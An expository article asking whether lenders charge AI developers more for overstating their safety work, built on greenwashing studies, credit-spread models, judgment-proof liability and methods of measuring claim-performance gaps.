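# Do Credit Markets Price Overstated Safety Claims by AI Developers? Evidence from Greenwashing in Bonds and Loans

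## Credit spreads, safety claims and the question

A company pays more interest to borrow than a safe government does. The difference, called the credit spread, grows with lenders' doubts about being repaid. For some years economists have asked whether greenwashing, or presenting a company as better for the environment than its conduct warrants, helps widen this spread. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make comparable claims about safety. They publish testing policies and promise to release new systems with care, and outsiders can check only part of what they say. Since 2025 some of these companies have also become very large borrowers. Do lenders charge a developer more when it overstates its safety work?

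Some lenders charge companies more for greenwashing. Hussain, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Greenwashing Pay Off?*, studied 3,810 bond issues by 592 US companies between 2003 and 2017. Companies that claimed more than they did for the environment paid about 7 basis points more (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point) for each standard deviation of the gap between claims and action, which is roughly the difference between a typical company and a fairly boastful one. The extra charge was larger in polluting industries and for companies that outsiders know little about. Taddeo, Regoli and colleagues (2026), in *Green Talk, Costly Walk*, found a similar charge among 411 large US companies, but only for those that overclaim persistently. A company's cost of debt did not change in step with year-to-year changes in its gap. In Asia, *The Price of Trust* (Dryden and Pulieri,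 2025) found that issuers of certified green bonds borrow at a discount, while issuers pay a penalty on bonds that carry only their own green label.

Other evidence points the opposite way. HKUST IEMS, an institute for emerging-market research in Hong Kong, reports that institutional investors tend to favour green bond issuers with a high risk of greenwashing. Investors' preference for green debt also changes over time. *The Reversal of the Green Bond Premium* (Wollny, Derwall and colleagues, 2025) found that the lower yield investors once accepted on green bonds has disappeared and then reversed.

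No study has yet shown that lenders charge companies more for overstating the safety of their AI. The closest study, *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), examines a different kind of exaggeration, by Chinese listed companies that talked about AI more than their patents justified. After a national plan made AI a priority in 2021, these companies' cost of debt rose by 12.5 basis points relative to that of other companies.

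### How companies borrow

A bond is a loan split into tradable pieces, which a company sells to investors. The company pays them interest and returns the principal on a fixed date. Eufinger and Sakasai (2026) report in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* that when Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, its 30-year bond carried a spread of 98 basis points over US government bonds. If the government was paying 4.70% at the time, Meta would have paid 5.68%.

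In a syndicated loan, several banks lend under one contract, which they negotiate privately with the borrower. The banks can ask for documents that bond investors never see, and outsiders often learn little about the terms. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *ESG Lending*, examined loans whose interest rate moves with the borrower's environmental or social performance. For about 37% of them, the public could not find out which measurable targets applied or how they affected the terms. In private credit, investment funds and insurers, rather than banks, lend directly to a company or to a separate company set up to own a particular asset. Meta financed a data centre in Louisiana this way, through a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl.

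Most bond investors rely on credit ratings instead of investigating each borrower from scratch. These are letter grades that agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's give for the likelihood that a borrower will pay in full and on time. Grades of BBB- or better are investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, or junk. Many insurers and pension funds hold little or no junk debt, so a company that falls below investment grade loses a large group of possible lenders. That may be why Hussain and colleagues found a stronger greenwashing effect for companies close to the cutoff.

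Investors can also trade the risk of default separately from the debt. *Corporate Credit Risk Premia* (Berndt, Douglas and colleagues, 2018) describes a credit default swap as economically equivalent, with minor exceptions, to insurance on a bond. The buyer makes regular payments to the seller. If the company defaults, the seller pays the difference between the bond's face value and its value after the default. At a rate of 100 basis points, protection on $10 million of bonds costs $100,000 a year. If the company defaults and its bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays $6 million. Swap rates tend to reflect news somewhat faster than bond yields because nobody has to find and deliver a bond to make the trade.

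A company first sells a bond in the primary market, and if the bond has a fixed rate, the yield at that sale determines what the company pays until the bond matures. Investors then trade the bond among themselves in the secondary market. If they lose confidence in the company, the bond's price falls and the next buyer earns a higher yield, but the company's interest bill stays the same until it borrows again. Kim and Pouget (2025), in *Do carbon emissions affect the cost of capital?*, found that companies with high carbon emissions face wider spreads in the secondary market but not in the primary market. A penalty that appears only in secondary-market prices costs current bondholders money but may never raise the company's borrowing costs.

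### What a spread contains

A lender who expects to lose something each year on average has to earn at least that much extra to break even. Most lenders want more, because losses are uncertain and because a corporate bond can be hard to sell in a hurry. To a first approximation:

**spread = yearly default probability × share of the loan lost in default + premiums for risk and illiquidity**

Amato and Remolona (2003) give an example in *The credit spread puzzle*. If a company has a 0.5% chance of default each year and investors recover half their money when it happens, the expected loss is 0.5% × 50%, or 25 basis points a year. Actual spreads are far wider than expected losses. Between 1997 and 2003, US bonds rated BBB with three to five years to maturity had an average spread of 171 basis points and an expected loss of about 20. State taxes on corporate bond interest explain part of the difference.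 Amato and Remolona attribute much of the rest to lenders facing a small chance of a large loss and no chance of a comparable gain. Even a portfolio of 100 bonds does not diversify this risk away. With the same probabilities and $3 million invested, the expected loss is $7,500, but there is a better than 1% chance of losing $45,000 or more.

The formula also turns an observed difference in spreads into something easier to picture. Take the 12.5 basis points from China and suppose that lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, which is close to the historical figure for US junk bonds. If the whole increase pays for expected losses, the yearly default probability must have risen by

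12.5 basis points ÷ 0.60 ≈ 21 basis points, or about 0.21 percentage points.

That is one extra failure a year among roughly 480 such companies. The borrower pays $1.25 million more each year on $1 billion of debt. The conversion is only an illustration, because Xu and colleagues measured the overall cost of debt, not the spread on a bond.

The 0.21 points are probably an overestimate, because premiums usually rise along with expected loss. Berndt and colleagues found that a 10% increase in expected losses goes with an increase of only 5.4% in the swap rate, but the swap rate is so much larger that it still rises by more basis points. At the BBB averages above, their ratio implies that an extra 12.5 basis points requires less than 3 basis points of additional expected loss, or a default probability about 0.05 percentage points higher. This estimate is rough because the two papers cover different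 years and instruments. It also leaves out the possibility that lenders expect no additional defaults and are just less sure of what they know about the company.

Premiums also change for reasons unrelated to any one borrower. In the data of Berndt and colleagues, the median premium per unit of expected loss was 0.75 in March 2005 and 9.7 in January 2009, during the financial crisis. Spreads can also change because the benchmark does. In late 2025 corporate spreads looked unusually narrow, and the Bank for International Settlements, in *Compressed credit spreads and the quest for a risk-free rate* (2025), traced part of this to heavy government borrowing, which had raised the government yields that analysts subtract from corporate yields. A developer's spread on a given day therefore reveals little about its safety claims. Researchers have to compare it with the spreads of similar companies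 at the same time, or track how the difference changes after an event.

### Claims, work and the gap between them

A developer's *safety narrative* is what it says publicly about how safe its systems are and how much it does to make them safe. Its *substantive safety work* is the safety measures that others can check, such as tests run, staff and computing power assigned, and commitments kept. The *claim-work gap* is the difference between the two. A developer has a gap if it promises outside testing of every new system before release but releases half of them without it. There is no gap if a developer promises nothing and tests nothing, even if its systems are dangerous.

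This definition follows the greenwashing literature. Hussain and colleagues scored each company on 23 symbolic items, which record how it describes its environmental conduct, and 22 substantial ones, which record changes in its practices and long-term investments. They put the two scores on a common scale and measured the imbalance. Taddeo and colleagues measured how far each company's disclosure and performance scores were from that year's average, then subtracted performance from disclosure. This kind of gap is relative, so if every AI developer exaggerated to the same degree, all of them would score zero, and a comparison of their borrowing costs would show no effect of exaggeration even if lenders distrusted the entire industry.

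A gap does not prove deceit either. A developer that announces an ambitious testing programme in January and hires the staff in June has a five-month gap. Xu and colleagues faced the same problem when comparing AI claims with patents, so they checked what happened to companies whose claims exceeded what their patents supported. These companies were more likely to receive government innovation subsidies and, later, to break regulations, which fits exaggeration better than early ambition.

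### Danger, overstatement and AI washing

Suppose two developers, A and B, have the same products, debts and safety work, and each employs 50 people to test its systems. A reports the correct number, but B claims to employ 200. Each has a 0.2% chance a year of an accident so costly that it cannot repay its lenders, who would then lose 60% of their money. That risk adds 12 basis points to each company's spread, before any premiums. If lenders know all this and still charge B 20 basis points and A only 12, the extra 8 are a price for overstatement. Lenders might charge it because B could face lawsuits, or because they suspect that a company that inflates its safety staff also inflates its accounts.

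A third hypothetical developer, C, employs 10 testers, says so truthfully, and runs a 0.5% risk of the same accident. Lenders charge C 30 basis points for that risk, so it pays more than either of the others even though it has made no false claims.

Real data mix the two prices together. A company can have a wide gap because it claims a lot or because it does little, and one that does little may well be more dangerous. Suppose C began to claim 50 testers. Its gap would widen, but its spread might stay at 30. A researcher comparing gaps with spreads would then see a boastful company paying more than A, even though lenders were charging only for danger. The main estimates of Taddeo and colleagues could be explained this way, because they control for size, profitability, revenue growth, debt, industry and year, but not separately for how well each company performs. To isolate the price of overstatement,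 a study has to hold the work constant and let only the claims vary.

B can also pay less than A. If lenders cannot see the work and believe B, they may put its risk at 0.1% and charge it 6 basis points, half of what A pays. When the truth emerges, B's spread doubles to 12 basis points. B has then lost its discount but still pays no more than an honest company with the same risk. The Chinese result looks more like a lost discount than a fine, because the companies that exaggerated their AI had borrowed more cheaply than others before 2021 and lost most of that advantage afterwards.

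Xu and colleagues measured *AI washing*, the overstatement of a company's use of AI or its ability in it. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over claims about AI-driven investing that, in its view, they could not substantiate (Fortune, 2026). Neither case concerned whether the software was safe. The distinction matters to lenders because the losses follow different patterns. A company that exaggerates what its AI can do may earn less than it forecast, and customers will find out fairly soon. A company that exaggerates its AI's safety may lose nothing for years and then a great deal at once, after an accident or a lawsuit. Evidence that lenders detect AI washing is therefore weak evidence that they would detect overstated safety claims.

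Lenders charge for some AI risks that involve no false claims. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, followed US corporate bonds for two years on either side of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Spreads widened more for companies whose workers do many tasks that generative AI could take over, by almost 8 basis points per standard deviation of exposure compared with otherwise similar companies. Those companies' shares rose at the same time. Shareholders' gains have no upper limit if a reorganisation around AI succeeds, but bondholders receive at most their interest and principal, so greater uncertainty can please shareholders and worry bondholders. The result shows that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it concerns borrowers' exposure to the technology, not the safety of AI systems or the honesty of their makers.

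This question mattered little in practice until recently, because the largest US technology companies paid for their investments mostly out of their own earnings. That changed in 2025, when bond sales by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from $20 billion to $109 billion, according to Eufinger and Sakasai. Large banks supply only a fraction of the debt of AI-related borrowers, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, so bondholders and private funds bear much of the risk. Alphabet and Meta have advertising income to support their debt however their AI systems perform, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no such second business. In September 2026 their bankers were reportedly pressing for quick investment-grade ratings, which would open the corporate bond market to the two companies (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*).

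## Why a lender would or would not care about a false claim

Lenders have a financial reason to care about a developer's false safety claim if it hides a higher chance of default or a smaller recovery after a default, but they may have none if it hides only a danger to other people.

### What a creditor can gain and lose

The economist Robert Merton turned the creditor's position, with its capped gains and larger possible losses, into a formula in 1974, as Carr recounts in *Harvard's Financial Scientist* (2006). Suppose a company owes a single sum F on a fixed date. If its assets are then worth more than F, the creditors receive F and the shareholders keep the rest. If the assets are worth less, the creditors take them and the shareholders get nothing. Writing A for the value of the assets on that date:

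**creditors receive min(A, F) = F − max(F − A, 0)**

The last term is the payoff of a put option, a contract that lets its holder sell something at an agreed price. In effect, the creditors have made a safe loan and also given the shareholders the right to hand over the company instead of paying. The creditors can never receive more than F or lose more than they lent. Merton priced the shareholders' right with the option formula he had helped to develop, which gives the value of the debt today, D:

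**D = V·N(−d₊) + F·e^(−rτ)·N(d₋), where d± = [ln(V/F) + (r ± σ²/2)τ] / (σ√τ)**

V is the current value of the assets, r is the safe interest rate, τ is the number of years until the debt is due, and σ is the yearly volatility of the assets. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d.

Suppose a company has assets worth 100 and a debt of 40 due in five years, and the safe rate is 4%. If the volatility of its assets is 30%, the debt is worth 32.0 today and carries a spread of about 45 basis points. If the volatility is 40%, the debt is worth 30.3 and the spread is about 154 basis points. The assets are worth 100 in both cases, so the shareholders gain the 1.7 that the creditors lose. A lender who learns that a developer tests its systems less than it claimed might therefore want a wider spread, even if the lender doesn't expect the developer to earn less on average.

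Merton's model assumes that a company's value changes smoothly. Later tests showed that the model overvalued short-term debt, and Carr suggests that sudden jumps in asset values may be one reason. An AI accident would cause such a jump. Under Merton's assumption, even with 40% volatility, the example company's assets would have to fall by about eight standard deviations to drop below 40 within a month. A catastrophic accident could reduce them that much in a day, so the model makes a one-month loan to a dangerous company look almost riskless.

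Analysts can estimate V and σ from share prices, which sometimes give lenders early warning. Xerox shares fell from $29.75 in March 2000 to $4.63 at the end of the year, and Moody's did not cut the company's rating to junk until December. But share prices reflect only the problems that shareholders have noticed. If shareholders also believe a false safety claim, the model's estimate of the spread will be too low.

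### Four channels from a false claim to a wider spread

A false claim can lead to *fines and lawsuits*. These widen the spread only if someone discovers the gap between the claim and the work, a law punishes it, and the penalty comes before the debt is due and is large enough to threaten repayment. *Climate Regulatory Risks and Corporate Bonds* (Seltzer, Starks and Zhu, 2022) shows that US bond investors charge for expected legal costs. After the Paris climate agreement of December 2015, spreads on bonds from the 15 industries with the highest carbon emissions rose by about 38 basis points relative to other bonds. Spreads and ratings moved more for polluters in states that enforce environmental law strictly, and spreads partly recovered after the 2016 presidential election made new rules less likely. However, the study measured companies' environmental performance and did not test whether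 they described it honestly.

The main reason a lender might not care about an AI developer's false claim is that the resulting bill may be too small to affect credit risk much. In Merton's formula, a fine of 5, a twentieth of the example company's assets, widens its spread only from about 45 to 53 basis points. An ordinary fine would hardly affect Alphabet or Meta, but it might matter to a developer with less income to fall back on, particularly if a court also ordered it to withdraw a product. A lender whose loan ends in three years also has little to fear from a judgment in six. After the Paris agreement, insurers, which tend to invest for longer, reduced their holdings of the affected bonds, while mutual funds kept or increased theirs.

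A lender who catches a borrower exaggerating may doubt its other statements. Suppose one developer in ten inflates its revenue forecasts, and half of these also overstate their safety work, compared with one in ten of the honest forecasters. A lender who discovers an overstatement about safety should then raise its estimate of the probability that the developer inflates its forecasts from 10% to 36%. If developers that inflate their forecasts have a yearly default probability of 1% instead of 0.5%, and lenders lose 60% in a default, the discovery adds about 8 basis points to the spread. If instead four in ten honest forecasters overstate their safety work, the probability rises only to 12% and the spread by less than 1 basis point.

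This channel therefore depends on how common exaggeration is among AI developers, which nobody has measured well. It also requires lenders to rely on the borrower's word. They probably rely on it more with OpenAI and Anthropic than with Alphabet and Meta, which can repay from advertising income.

Lenders might also draw conclusions about *management's character*, since executives who skip promised safety tests may also borrow recklessly or ignore other rules. This inference works only if people behave similarly in different parts of their job and if the gap between claim and practice comes from their decisions. The Chinese companies that exaggerated their AI were later more likely to break regulations, which supports the inference. But in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) found that among 200 large European companies in 2023, the strongest predictor of a wide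 gap between environmental disclosure and performance was membership of a flagship stock index. They attribute this to the pressure on prominent companies to disclose, although the effect vanished when they used a different rating agency's scores. AI developers are also very prominent, and many people press them to publish safety policies. A vague policy that nobody follows may therefore reveal little about a chief executive, though a specific promise that the chief executive made and then quietly dropped would reveal more.

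Finally, some investors *value good conduct itself* and accept less interest from companies they approve of. They affect the spread only if they buy so much of the debt that a company cannot replace them with other lenders at the same price. Green bond buyers seem to have had that influence until the discount disappeared. Many investors would need to value AI safety in the same way, because the largest developers sell bonds by the tens of billions of dollars. They would also need a way to tell which developers deserve the discount. This channel is the least supported of the four when applied to AI safety.

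### When a claim tells lenders anything

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when an employer, or a lender, can learn something from what the other side chooses to display. In its example, workers produce either 1 or 2, and employers cannot tell them apart before hiring. Education does not raise output, but y units cost the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay out of school if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive attend if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and employers can then tell the groups apart by their education. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

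Suppose two AI developers each have $1 billion of debt. Lenders would charge a developer 20 basis points if they knew it was careful and 50 if they knew it was careless, so a reputation for care saves $3 million a year. Letting outsiders test every new system costs the careful developer $2 million a year. It costs the careless one $5 million, because the testers find more faults and delay more releases. Only the careful developer gains by paying for the tests, so lenders can treat them as evidence of care. Publishing a safety policy costs either developer only $50,000, so both do it and lenders can't use the policy to tell them apart.

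If lenders cannot distinguish the policy from the tests, they charge both developers the same spread, which economists call *pooling*. With equal numbers of careful and careless developers, everyone pays 35 basis points. The careful developer overpays by $1.5 million a year, the careless one underpays by the same amount, and neither can lower its interest bill by testing more. If a journalist then exposes the careless developer, its spread rises from 35 to 50 basis points, again because it loses a discount rather than because lenders add a penalty.

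Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki found that companies in their European data had narrower gaps if they used more renewable energy or spent more on environmental equipment, as Spence's argument would predict. But this result follows partly from the researchers' choice to measure performance by emissions, which renewable energy reduces.

A legal penalty can make a claim informative even if the claim costs almost nothing to make, because an honest company does not expect to pay the penalty. In the example, a false claim saves the careless developer $3 million a year. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, the penalty has to exceed $30 million to make lying unprofitable. A company that sells bonds every year also has a reputation to protect, unlike Spence's job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build one.

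Spence also warned that a signal may reveal one quality and not another. A large testing budget may be easier for a rich developer to afford than for a careful one. Lenders would then be right to charge the rich developer less, but they would be rewarding its wealth rather than its care.

### Harm larger than the company

Even lenders who know exactly how dangerous a developer is will charge only for the losses they could bear themselves. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 would lose the same amount in an accident that creates a $100,000 liability as in one that creates a $30,000 liability, and so has the same reason to avoid either. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because the utility can lose only $100 million.

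In Shavell's model, a company chooses a level of care that costs x and reduces the probability of an accident to p(x). If the accident does harm L, society is best off when the company minimises x + p(x)·L. A risk-neutral company that must pay for any accident it causes, but has assets y smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)·y instead, so it takes too little care. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. For that rule to work with AI, courts would have to know what proper care is.

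Return to the company with assets of 100 and debt of 40. Suppose that each year it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does harm of 1,000 and wipes it out:

**creditors' expected loss = 1% × 40 = 0.4 a year at most**

**expected harm = 1% × 1,000 = 10 a year**

The creditors bear at most 4% of the expected harm. If the company's assets all go to the victims, the shareholders bear another 6%, and the remaining 90% falls on the victims or whoever helps them. If the disaster were ten times as large, the creditors would still lose 0.4 a year, or 0.4% of the expected harm.

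The creditors may lose less than 0.4, depending on who has first claim to any surviving assets. If the assets survive and the creditors share them with the victims in proportion to what each is owed, they recover 3.8 of their 40 and expect to lose about 0.36 a year. If their loan is secured on assets that the disaster leaves intact, such as chips or a data centre, and those assets cover the debt, they may lose nothing.

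Yet 0.4 a year on a debt of 40 is 1%, or 100 basis points, slightly more than the spread on the 30-year bond Meta sold in October 2025. Lenders who believed the yearly risk of such a disaster was 1% would charge noticeably more for it, even though they would bear so little of the harm. Suppose a false safety claim persuades them that the risk is 0.2%. The spread falls from 100 to 20 basis points and the company saves 0.32 a year, while the expected harm remains 10. Lenders as a group could afford to spend up to 0.32 a year to find out the truth. For a company with $40 billion of debt, that is $320 million. But if 400 investors hold the debt in equal parts, each has only $800,000 a year at stake and would prefer that another investor pay for the investigation.

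### Whether capped gains make lenders cautious

One objection to this pessimism is that lenders should be more careful than shareholders because their gains are capped. This effect seems to have appeared in the bond market after ChatGPT's release. The disaster example shows the limits of this caution.

Suppose the company can save money by cutting safety work, but doing so raises the yearly probability of the disaster from zero to 1%. The shareholders have 60 at stake, so if the interest rate stays the same, they gain if the cut saves more than 0.6 a year. If the creditors notice the cut and charge an extra 0.4, the shareholders gain only if it saves more than 1.0. Society as a whole gains only if it saves more than 10.

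The creditors' caution thus prevents cuts that save between 0.6 and 1.0 a year, but not those that save between 1.0 and 10, even though these do more harm than good. A false claim removes even this limited restraint, because creditors who have not noticed the cut charge nothing extra. Fixed-rate debt also removes it until the company borrows again.

Safety work can also worry lenders. Suppose a measure costs 2 a year and cuts the probability of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It reduces expected harm by 5, but reduces shareholders' expected losses by only 0.3 and creditors' by 0.2, so neither group would want to pay for it. A developer that turns down profitable contracts on safety grounds may also have less money to repay its debts.

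Large investors have another reason for caution. A pension fund that holds the developer's bonds may also own shares in companies that the disaster would damage, so it might accept a lower interest rate to lend to a safer developer. But it has little influence over the spread if the developer can borrow from lenders without such investments.

### When the law moves harm onto creditors

One remedy Shavell considered for the judgment-proof problem is to extend liability to others who have money and can control what the company does. American law did this to some lenders in 1990. The federal Superfund statute lets the government charge the clean-up of polluted land to anyone responsible, and the average clean-up cost about $30 million in 1995. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) describes how the appeals court for the southeastern United States ruled in the Fleet Factors case that a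 lender with a claim on a polluted site could be responsible if it was merely able to influence the borrower's environmental practices. Congress overturned that standard in 1996, and lenders were then liable only if they took part in running the site from day to day.

The change allowed Bellon to compare plants in the southeast, where lenders had been more exposed to liability, with plants elsewhere. In the 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, he reports that once lenders faced less liability, their borrowers cut investment in pollution control by 14.7% and polluted more. Production and employment changed little. Lenders who faced more liability charged more for their loans and may have shortened them so that they could check on borrowers more often.

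Economists had not agreed that lender liability would work this way. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) models a case in which it increases the number of accidents. A lender who may have to pay for an accident demands a larger repayment if no accident happens, which leaves the owner with less to protect by being careful. Pitchford's model supports making lenders liable for part of the harm, and the disaster example suggests why full liability could be impractical. If creditors had to pay the 900 that the company could not, as well as losing their 40, their expected loss would be 9.4 a year. They would have to charge 23.5 percentage points above the safe rate, and the company would probably be unable to borrow at all.

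Courts can also shift losses onto creditors without ordering them to pay. Before 2008, American companies could often escape the cost of old pollution by going through bankruptcy, which left more money for their lenders. In July 2008 a federal court ordered Apex Oil, which had gone through bankruptcy in the 1980s, to clean up a contaminated site at a cost of about $150 million. The court reasoned that the statute entitled the government to a clean-up rather than a payment, so bankruptcy had not cancelled the duty. After the ruling, lenders to similar companies had to expect that clean-up costs would come out of the companies' assets before the lenders were repaid.

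*Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) found that bond and share prices fell after the ruling for heavy polluters close to bankruptcy. Banks charged these companies wider spreads on new loans, and agencies lowered their ratings. The companies did more to prevent pollution and released less of the chemicals the ruling covered, but no less of other chemicals. The ruling came only weeks before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, which could have widened weak companies' spreads anyway. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing heavy polluters with lighter polluters that were also at risk of default.

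Lenders therefore respond when the law makes them bear some of the cost of harm a borrower causes. Both cases concern actual or possible pollution, regardless of what the company had said about it. A similar rule for AI accidents would give lenders a reason to examine a developer's safety work, and false claims would matter to them because they make that work harder to assess. The rule would have less effect on a developer with little chance of bankruptcy, just as the Apex ruling had no clear effect on the borrowing costs of financially strong polluters.

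### Expected rescue

Lenders also have less reason to care about danger if they expect someone else to repay them. In 1984 the US government protected all the creditors of Continental Illinois, a large failing bank, and investors had reason to think it would do the same for others. *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields* (Flannery and Sorescu, 1996) studies bank bonds that are repaid after other debts if the bank fails. In the mid-1980s, spreads on these bonds had little relation to each bank's risk. As the government became less willing to absorb investors' losses, the spreads began to follow the banks' risks. Flannery and Sorescu conclude that investors could tell safer banks from riskier ones, but they do not claim that wider spreads made the banks behave better.

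The 2008 crisis led to a similar change. Acharya and Anginer found that before the US reforms that followed the crisis, large financial companies' spreads responded less to risk than smaller companies' spreads did. After 2012 the difference was gone. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) estimate that, for the same risk of insolvency, the largest US banks paid roughly 170% more for wholesale debt (money raised from professional investors) as expectations of a bailout fell.

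If lenders in the disaster example expected an 80% chance of a government rescue, the spread would fall from 100 to 20 basis points even if the developer made no false claim. A government might well support an AI developer that ran short of money if its armed forces or hospitals relied on that developer, but it would find it harder to justify repaying the bondholders if the developer had just caused a disaster. Private guarantees, such as Broadcom's for AI-related debt, can also give lenders less reason to care about safety claims, because a lender with a sound guarantee can study the guarantor's finances instead of the developer's safety work.

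## Measuring greenwashing and comparing borrowing costs across companies

Researchers have to measure how far each company's claims exceed its conduct and then compare borrowing costs, because theory alone can't settle whether lenders charge companies more for making false claims.

### Disclosure minus performance

The measure that Taddeo and colleagues use, disclosure minus performance, is a common one. Their disclosure score comes from Bloomberg, which rates how much environmental, social and governance (ESG) information a company publishes, and their performance score from LSEG, another financial data company. They express both in standard deviations (SD):

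**gap = (disclosure − average disclosure) / SD of disclosure − (performance − average performance) / SD of performance**

A company that scores 57 on both the disclosure and performance scales can still count as a greenwasher. If the average disclosure score is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, the company discloses 0.7 standard deviations more than average. If the average performance score is 60 and the standard deviation is 15, it performs 0.2 standard deviations worse than average. Its gap is 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9, so it counts as a greenwasher. If its rivals publish fuller reports the next year and the average disclosure score rises to 55, its gap shrinks to 0.4 without any change in what it says or does.

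Taddeo and colleagues also calculate the gap from percentile ranks, which extreme scores distort less. If both scores follow a bell curve, the company ranks above 76% of its peers on disclosure and above 42% on performance, a gap of 0.34.

The two scores can diverge because raters judge reporting separately from conduct. Weber, who co-wrote the study, explains in Smith School of Business' *The High Cost of Looking Green* that a complete and well-written report earns "a 10 out of 10 for reporting", whether the company's emissions are high or low. This is also a weakness of the measure, because a steelmaker that publishes exact figures for its high emissions can have a wide gap even if it has never claimed to be clean.

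### What companies leave out

Another measure looks for companies that publish their harmless figures and omit the damaging ones. Gomes, Marsat and colleagues (2024), in *Does religiosity influence corporate greenwashing behavior?*, calculate it with data from Trucost, a company that lists the environmental indicators relevant to each industry and puts a dollar cost on the damage behind each one:

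**selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of damage cost disclosed**

A company with ten relevant indicators might publish eight that account for $20 million of its $100 million in yearly damage, and omit its carbon emissions and water use. Its score is the share of indicators it publishes minus the share of damage they account for, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Any score above zero counts as greenwashing. The honest steelmaker publishes everything, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0.

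This measure cannot detect slogans or false figures. Trucost also estimates damage from a company's sales and the typical damage per dollar of sales in its industry, so it cannot distinguish an unusually dirty plant from a clean one. Among 601 US companies, those based in more religious counties disclosed less selectively. Gomes and colleagues attribute this to managers' aversion to risk, which would mean managers consider selective disclosure risky.

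### Promotional and substantive text

Other researchers work from a company's own words. They sort the environmental terms in its reports into promotional ones, such as "green development", and substantive ones, which describe something the company has done. Writing P and S for the two counts, they calculate either of these:

**greenwashing ratio = P / (S + 1)**

**substantive share = S / (S + P)**

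A report with 30 promotional and 9 substantive terms has a ratio of 3 and a substantive share of 23%. Sorting the terms by hand takes a long time, so Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models in *DeepGreen*. A model picks out the environmental terms in a Chinese annual report, then classifies each one by whether the surrounding text describes a real improvement, using search results as extra evidence. They applied the system to the environmental sections of 9,369 annual reports from 2021 to 2023 and spent less than $300 on the experiments.

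They call a company a greenwasher if its substantive share is above average but an outside agency rates its environmental performance below average. About 23% of the reports met both conditions. The companies behind them were around 6 percentage points more likely to receive an environmental penalty that year, and the overall penalty rate was 52%.

Oddly, a company that writes only slogans avoids the label under this rule because its substantive share is low. The link with penalties is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a poor environmental rating is half of the definition. Companies with poor ratings may break more rules regardless of what they write, and Xu, Li and colleagues did not control for the rating separately. They also did not test whether lenders charge companies with the label more.

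*Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 works on automated text analysis and found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases against which to check such systems. Models identify climate topics almost perfectly, but they have more trouble telling a specific commitment from a vague one, and human readers often disagree about that too. DeepGreen scored about 90% on a standard accuracy measure when it judged terms in context, but this score measures its agreement with students who had labelled a sample, not its ability to detect deception.

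### Spending less than expected

Spending is harder to fake than text. *Greenwashing Risks in the Corporate Green Bond Markets* (Chan and Wan, 2026), the HKUST IEMS brief, estimates how much each green bond issuer would normally spend on the environment and treats any shortfall as a sign of greenwashing risk. Across 112 issuers, a 1% rise in environmental spending was associated with 1.5 percentage points lower growth in emissions relative to business size, so the spending seems to reflect real work. The study of AI washing in China uses a similar measure, the amount of AI talk that a company's patents don't explain.

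An older approach is to check whether a company's environmental performance improved after it sold a green bond. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA, 2022) classed issuers as greenwashers if it did not. About a third of 643 issuers were greenwashers by this test, according to Sustainable Investor's *"Greenwashing" Issuers Undermining Green Bond Market*. But a company's emissions can also change because its customers buy more or less. Chan and Wan found that their spending measure predicted changes in emissions in energy and utilities, while traditional measures did not.

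Issuers with large shortfalls pay higher yields. They are also smaller, carry more debt relative to their size and invest less in general. A company short of cash would cut its environmental budget and pay more to borrow even if no lender suspected it of greenwashing. Large investors tended to reduce their holdings in these issuers, and increased them only when the issuer also had little capacity to cut emissions. This qualifies the earlier finding that such investors favour likely greenwashers.

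### How the choice of rating changes the result

Disagreement between rating agencies is a further problem for all measures that rely on ratings. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement, while correlations between ESG ratings are often below 0.60. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki tested how this disagreement affects a greenwashing measure. For their 200 European companies, they compared disclosure with emissions per euro of revenue, standardising both within each industry. They first measured disclosure by each company's grade from CDP, an organisation that collects climate questionnaires. Then they replaced that grade with LSEG's environmental score and kept the same emissions figures.

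The two versions of the gap had a correlation of only 0.54, and even this overstates their agreement because both contain the same emissions figures. Two such gaps would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if the disclosure scores were unrelated to each other and to emissions. If both gaps follow a bell curve, then at a correlation of 0.54 about 32% of companies, or 64 of the 200, would count as greenwashers under one version but not the other.

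The flagship-index effect fell from 0.78 with CDP's grades to 0.02 with LSEG's scores. The link with renewable energy remained, as expected, because the emissions half of the measure stayed the same.

Researchers disagree about whether a rating belongs on the disclosure or the performance side of the greenwashing gap. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki use an LSEG score to measure disclosure, while Taddeo and colleagues use one to measure performance. A company with a high LSEG score therefore tends to have a wider gap in the first study and a narrower gap in the second.

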